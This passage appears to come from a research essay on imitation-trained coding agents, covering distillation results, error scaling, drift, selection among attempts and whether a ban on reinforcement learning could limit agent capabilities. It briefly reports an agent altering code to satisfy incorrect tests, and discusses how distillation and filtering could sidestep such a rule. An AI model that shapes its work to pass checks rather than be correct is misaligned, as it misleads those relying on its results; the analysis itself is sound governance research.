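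A teacher's score is also a poor predictor of how much a student can learn from it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GLM-4.5-Air are about equally good at these tasks, but when Shen and colleagues trained students on nearly 5,000 demonstrations from each, Claude's student solved 30.0% and GLM's solved 38.5%. They attribute part of the difference to GLM's longer written reasoning. When they deleted the reasoning from GLM's transcripts and kept only the tool calls, the student's score fell from 41% to 23%.

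Companies hide the full reasoning of their best models partly to prevent others from copying them. Kopiczko and colleagues showed that summaries can partly replace the hidden reasoning. They trained their students on Luna's actions and the brief reasoning summaries that OpenAI's interface returns. Compared with training on the actions alone, this raised the 4B student's score from 18.0% to 27.8% and the 32B student's from 27.8% to 35.2%.

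### Drift

Li and colleagues found that small student models trained on states they had reached themselves scored four to six points higher than those trained by cloning. Drift therefore limited the cloned students' performance, but it explained only a small part of the gap between their scores and a perfect score.

Larger agents trained by imitation show some of the same symptoms. Ahmad and colleagues ran their agent in two software frameworks. In one of them, it got stuck in a loop in 5% to 10% of cases and used up its allowance of turns. On a multilingual benchmark, it solved 48.4% of tasks in that framework and 57.1% in the other. Shen and colleagues saw loops when they connected their agent to a program whose tools returned results in a slightly unfamiliar format. The agent repeatedly checked an edit it had already made correctly. The software caused this mismatch, not the agent's own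 mistakes, but the agent couldn't recover from it.

Running out of context is another possible symptom of drift. Luna needed an average of 17 turns per task. The 32B student that Kopiczko and colleagues trained on Luna's actions and summaries needed 38, and 37% of its runs ended because the transcript had filled the available context. However, the student may only have been slower to find the fault, and a larger budget would have allowed it more context.

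If drift made a student's errors multiply as tasks got longer, the student should fall further behind its teacher on harder benchmarks. We can't test this from success rates alone, but we can use the constant-rate model to convert a success rate $s$ into an error rate $\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon H \approx -\ln s$.

Ahmad and colleagues' best agent solved 61.7% of SWE-bench Verified and 36.8% of SWE-bench Pro. Its teacher for working without written reasoning scored 72.0% and 53.6%. The student's implied error rate is 1.5 times the teacher's on the first benchmark and 1.6 times on the second. This comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ in more than length, but it shows no sign that the student's errors grow uncontrollably on the harder tasks.

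### The learner's capacity

Capacity shows up most clearly when models of different sizes learn from the same data. The following results are for three such groups.

| Source and benchmark | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ludwig and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 52.7% (7B) | 60.8% (14B) | 62.2% (32B) |
| *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 13.0% (8B) | 20.2% (14B) | 27.4% (32B) |
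| *FACET* (2026), Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 24.7% (4B) | 35.6% (9B) | 47.6% (27B) |

In the first row, increasing model size from 7 to 14 billion parameters raised the score by eight points, but increasing it to 32 billion added little more than one. At that point, something other than size was the main limit, probably the teacher, which was only seven points ahead. On the terminal tasks in the second row, the score kept rising with size. All three models had started below 5%, so the larger ones did not simply begin with an advantage.

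Most of the performance gap between *FACET* models of different sizes existed before imitation training. Training on 1,200 demonstrations improved each model by about the same amount, between 6.8 and 8.2 points. But *SWE-Dev* (2025) found that larger models gained more from additional trajectories. These findings may both be true if the first thousand or so demonstrations mainly teach the format of the task, which small models can also learn, and later ones teach finer distinctions that small models can't represent.

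When Fu and colleagues increased model size from 32 to 72 billion parameters, the score rose 3.6 points to 66.0%. Nobody has published a comparable result for an agent trained only by imitation that is as large as today's leading models, so it isn't known at what size the gains stop.

### The price of a tenfold cut in error

Shen and colleagues reported their 32B student's score after training on each of seven amounts of data from one teacher, averaged over three runs. The table gives five of these scores and the error rates they imply, relative to the error rate with the smallest amount of data.

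| Demonstrations | Tasks solved | Relative error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 33.5% | 1.00 |
| 1,500 | 38.9% | 0.86 |
| 4,200 | 41.8% | 0.80 |
| 7,400 | 44.0% | 0.75 |
| 16,000 | 46.6% | 0.70 |

Forty times as many demonstrations reduced the error rate by 30%, or about 20% for each tenfold increase in data. If that trend continued, reducing the error rate in the last row tenfold, which would bring the success rate to about 93%, would take roughly 18 billion times as much data. Each demonstration cost about 19 cents to generate and train on, so this would cost about $50 trillion.

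The curve is even flatter in Ludwig and colleagues' data. Their 14B student learned from transcripts without code execution, and its score rose from 42.1% to 49.1% as the number of source tasks grew from 4,000 to 150,000. Its error rate fell by about 8% per tenfold increase in tasks.

Zeng et al. and Fu et al. both report that performance was still rising at the largest amount of data they tried. That is compatible with these estimates, because a score that gains a few points with every tenfold increase in data keeps rising, even though each further gain of that size requires ten times as much data.

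If the learner can represent its expert, the theory predicts a much smaller increase in data, at most about a hundredfold. The measured curves are much flatter than that, so a shortage of demonstrations can't be the whole explanation. Some tasks may be too hard for the learner however many examples it sees, and the expert fails at many of them too. The constant error rate is also only an approximation, because an agent may fail at some tasks every time rather than through random slips.

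Shen and colleagues fitted their own curve, which levels off at about 70%. Even with unlimited data, the error rate would fall only to a little under half its value at 16,000 demonstrations. They warn that the extrapolation is uncertain, and the ceiling is especially doubtful because it is almost 20 points above the teacher's score. The curve is more believable closer to the existing data, where it implies that the student would need around 100,000 demonstrations to match the teacher.

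Adding more of the same data is an inefficient way to improve these agents. From June 2025 to March 2026, the best scores of 32B imitators built on Qwen2.5 models rose from 38.0% (Zeng et al.) to 62.4% (Fu et al.). The implied per-step error rate halved with only about 1.6 times as many trajectories. The teachers, the choice of tasks and the software around the agent also changed, so we can't credit the gain to any one change.

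Studies that mainly changed data quality support the same conclusion. *Terminal-World* (2026) describes a 32B agent trained on 5,700 trajectories. It scored 4.5 points higher than the 32B agent from the earlier terminal study, which was trained on 490,500 examples. *From Patches to Trajectories* used the known correct fix for each task to decide which parts of the teacher's work were worth learning from, without showing the student the fix. With 1,800 trajectories, this method scored up to 10.8 points higher than training on every run that passed the tests.

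### When a copy beats its experts

The teacher's score is not a strict upper limit. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a transformer on records of chess games and found that it sometimes played better than every player in its data. They proved that low-temperature sampling can make this possible. If the model gives action $i$ the probability $p_i$, sampling at temperature $T$ changes it to

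$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Sampling at a temperature below 1 favors actions to which the model already assigns high probability. Suppose the experts choose the right action 90% of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over ten wrong actions. A perfect copy sampled at $T = 1$ is also right 90% of the time. At $T = 0.5$ it is right 99.9% of the time, because each wrong action is rare. Over 50 such choices, the chance of making no mistake rises from 0.5% to 94%. An imitator may therefore be more reliable on long routine tasks than the people it learned from.

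The gain is smaller if the experts tend to make the same mistake. If all the errors fall on a single wrong action, the chance of 50 correct choices at $T = 0.5$ is 54%. If most experts share a misconception, lowering the temperature makes the copy repeat it more often than they do. The method also needs demonstrations of every stage of the task, which the corridor example lacked.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this averaging-out of separate mistakes "skill denoising" and describes two other effects. In skill selection, the model relies on different experts for different questions, and so knows more than any one of them. In skill generalization, it combines what several experts know to answer a question that none of them could. The paper studied these effects with simulated experts who each knew part of a network of facts, and found that diverse data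 helped the model surpass its sources. A language model trained on the writing of millions of people has diverse data, but how much this helps it surpass those people on long tasks is an open question.

#### Keeping only successful demonstrations

Discarding failed runs can also let a copy outperform its expert, depending on why the expert fails. Suppose an expert solves 40% of tasks because it guesses at one crucial step and is right 40% of the time. The successful runs all contain the right guess, so if the right guesses follow some pattern, the copy can learn to guess right every time. If the expert instead always solves the same 40% of tasks and fails the rest, the successful runs include no examples of the rest, so filtering helps little.

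The evidence from coding is mixed on whether demonstrations need to be correct. Shen and colleagues compared demonstrations that reproduced the intended change fully, partly or not at all, and found that students trained on up to 7,400 of them performed about equally well. They suggest that a student first learns general skills, such as navigating a project, which failed runs show as well as successful ones. Correctness may begin to matter once the student has these skills. Filtering did help in the shopping and science experiments of Lan and colleagues.

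#### Choosing and checking at run time

A developer can also let the agent attempt a task several times and submit the best result. Zeng and colleagues raised their score from 38.0% to 47.0% this way. Ludwig and colleagues generated 32 attempts per task and used another model to choose between them. This raised the 32B agent's score by 4.5 points and those of smaller agents by up to 7.9. That would put the 32B agent at almost 67%, close to the 69.6% its teacher scored with a single attempt.

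The model that chose among the agent's attempts missed many correct solutions. With 16 attempts, perfect selection would have scored about 15 points higher. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* reports a similar result. After imitation alone, its agent solved 35.2% of the held-out tasks on the first attempt and 51.1% in at least one of eight attempts. Reinforcement learning raised the first-attempt rate to 43.0%, so a perfect checker choosing among eight attempts would have improved the imitation-trained agent's results more than reinforcement learning did.

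A poor checker can make an agent's work worse. When Tao and colleagues gave a coding agent tests written by an untrained copy of the same model, its score fell from 61.2% to 57.3% because it changed its code to satisfy incorrect tests. Tests written by a stronger model raised the score to 65.3%.

#### Specializing

A student can also match its teacher by specializing in one area. Shen and colleagues trained students on 8,000 demonstrations from a single project. The student solved 52.2% of tasks from the web framework Django, and the teacher solved 51.2%. On the mathematics library Sympy, the student solved 51.1% and the teacher 48.9%. The student can store knowledge of the project in its weights, while the teacher has to read the code again for each task.

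These differences are within the margin of error. The student scored lower than the teacher on a third project, and it scored lower on all three when both models could use longer transcripts, which the student had not been trained on. With longer transcripts, the student scored 48% on Sympy and the teacher 56%. The experiment shows that a much smaller copy can match its teacher under familiar conditions, but it is weak evidence that the copy can do better.

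### The dispute over a ceiling

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has argued that imitation is the wrong foundation for intelligence. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models learn to mimic what people say rather than to predict what will happen in the world. In his view, a system without a goal has no standard for judging its actions right or wrong, so it can't learn from their results. In an essay that year on what they called the era of experience, Sutton and David Silver also argued that useful human data is running out and that it can't contain discoveries beyond human understanding.

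Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a related objection about learning over long periods. Someone who works on a new problem for a year develops concepts and skills that nobody demonstrated, because their brain keeps changing as they work. A cloned model's weights stay fixed while it acts, so to develop such concepts and skills it would have to do a year's worth of learning within its context, and its training gave it no practice at that.

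Neither objection depends much on compounding error. Both allow that a copy could follow its expert faithfully for a very long time. They concern situations no expert has encountered, where imitation is indeed weak. Averaging out experts' slips makes a copy more reliable than they are, and combining their knowledge makes it broader, but neither lets it discover that all of them are wrong. Shen and colleagues, who work with imitation themselves, expect only modest gains over a teacher. They write that reinforcement learning may be the only way to improve the most capable models, since these have no stronger teacher.

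These objections have good answers when the task is less ambitious. Pretraining on text teaches a model to predict part of how the world behaves, because the text includes command outputs and reports of experiments as well as what people said. An agent can also learn from results within a single run without changing its weights. Zou and colleagues' model did this by keeping the changes that improved its results and dropping the others. It learned to do this from a teacher's demonstrations, and also did it on problems whose answers were not in those demonstrations.

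Most paid work is also well within the range of what some expert has already done. An imitator that combined the skills of many specialists and made fewer mistakes than any of them would be a very capable agent, even if it never discovered anything. The argument that imitation keeps an agent's capabilities low is therefore strong for original research that takes years, but much weaker for long jobs made up of familiar parts.

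The coding results show that agents trained by imitation can perform nearly as well as the models they imitate, but those models had learned from rewards, so the results can't settle Sutton's claim. A more direct test would use only human demonstrators, with their reasoning written out, on tasks that take days, but hardly any such recordings exist.

### Rules that allow imitation but bar reinforcement learning

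Results so far give little reason to rely on drift to keep agents weak at long tasks under a law or treaty that allowed developers to train agents on demonstrations but barred reinforcement learning on agent tasks. A 32B model that had only been pretrained solved 62.4% of a demanding benchmark after imitating about 13,000 runs.

Methods such as DAgger also remedy drift, and they are supervised learning by any ordinary definition. Anyone writing a rule to preserve drift would have to ban these methods too, and then decide whether to allow demonstrations that include a mistake and its correction.

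A larger gap in a rule about new training runs is that agents could still copy teachers that learned by reinforcement learning. Such teachers already exist, and the rule would not remove their capabilities. Kopiczko and colleagues showed with their student models that hiding a teacher's reasoning gives limited protection.

Imitation is also cheap. Shen and colleagues estimate that they can match DeepSWE's 42.2% for about $1,900, including the cost of generating the data, while training DeepSWE by reinforcement learning cost about $18,400 by the same accounting. A rule that pushed small developers toward imitation would favor the method that most of them can better afford. That method also needs less equipment, which leaves less for an inspector to find.

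Filtering would make the rule hard to enforce, because the code for training on a teacher's successful runs can be nearly the same as the code for training on the model's own. An inspector would need good records to tell which model produced the runs.

The ban could have more effect on developers of the strongest models, who have no better model to copy. In the experiments that trained the same model first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, the second stage added between 4 and 23 points. The ban might therefore slow the growth of the most advanced capabilities while doing little to stop other developers from catching up with existing ones.

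Drift could still matter most on very long tasks. If a job consisted of ten independent tasks like those in SWE-bench Verified, and all ten had to succeed, an agent that solves 62.4% of such tasks would finish the job about 1% of the time. One that matched Luna's 88.2% would finish it 28% of the time. Today's small imitators would be nearly useless for such a job even if they never drifted, because their error rate on each task is too high. Better teachers, larger students and better-chosen demonstrations all lower that rate, and agents could use all three while still being trained only by imitation.
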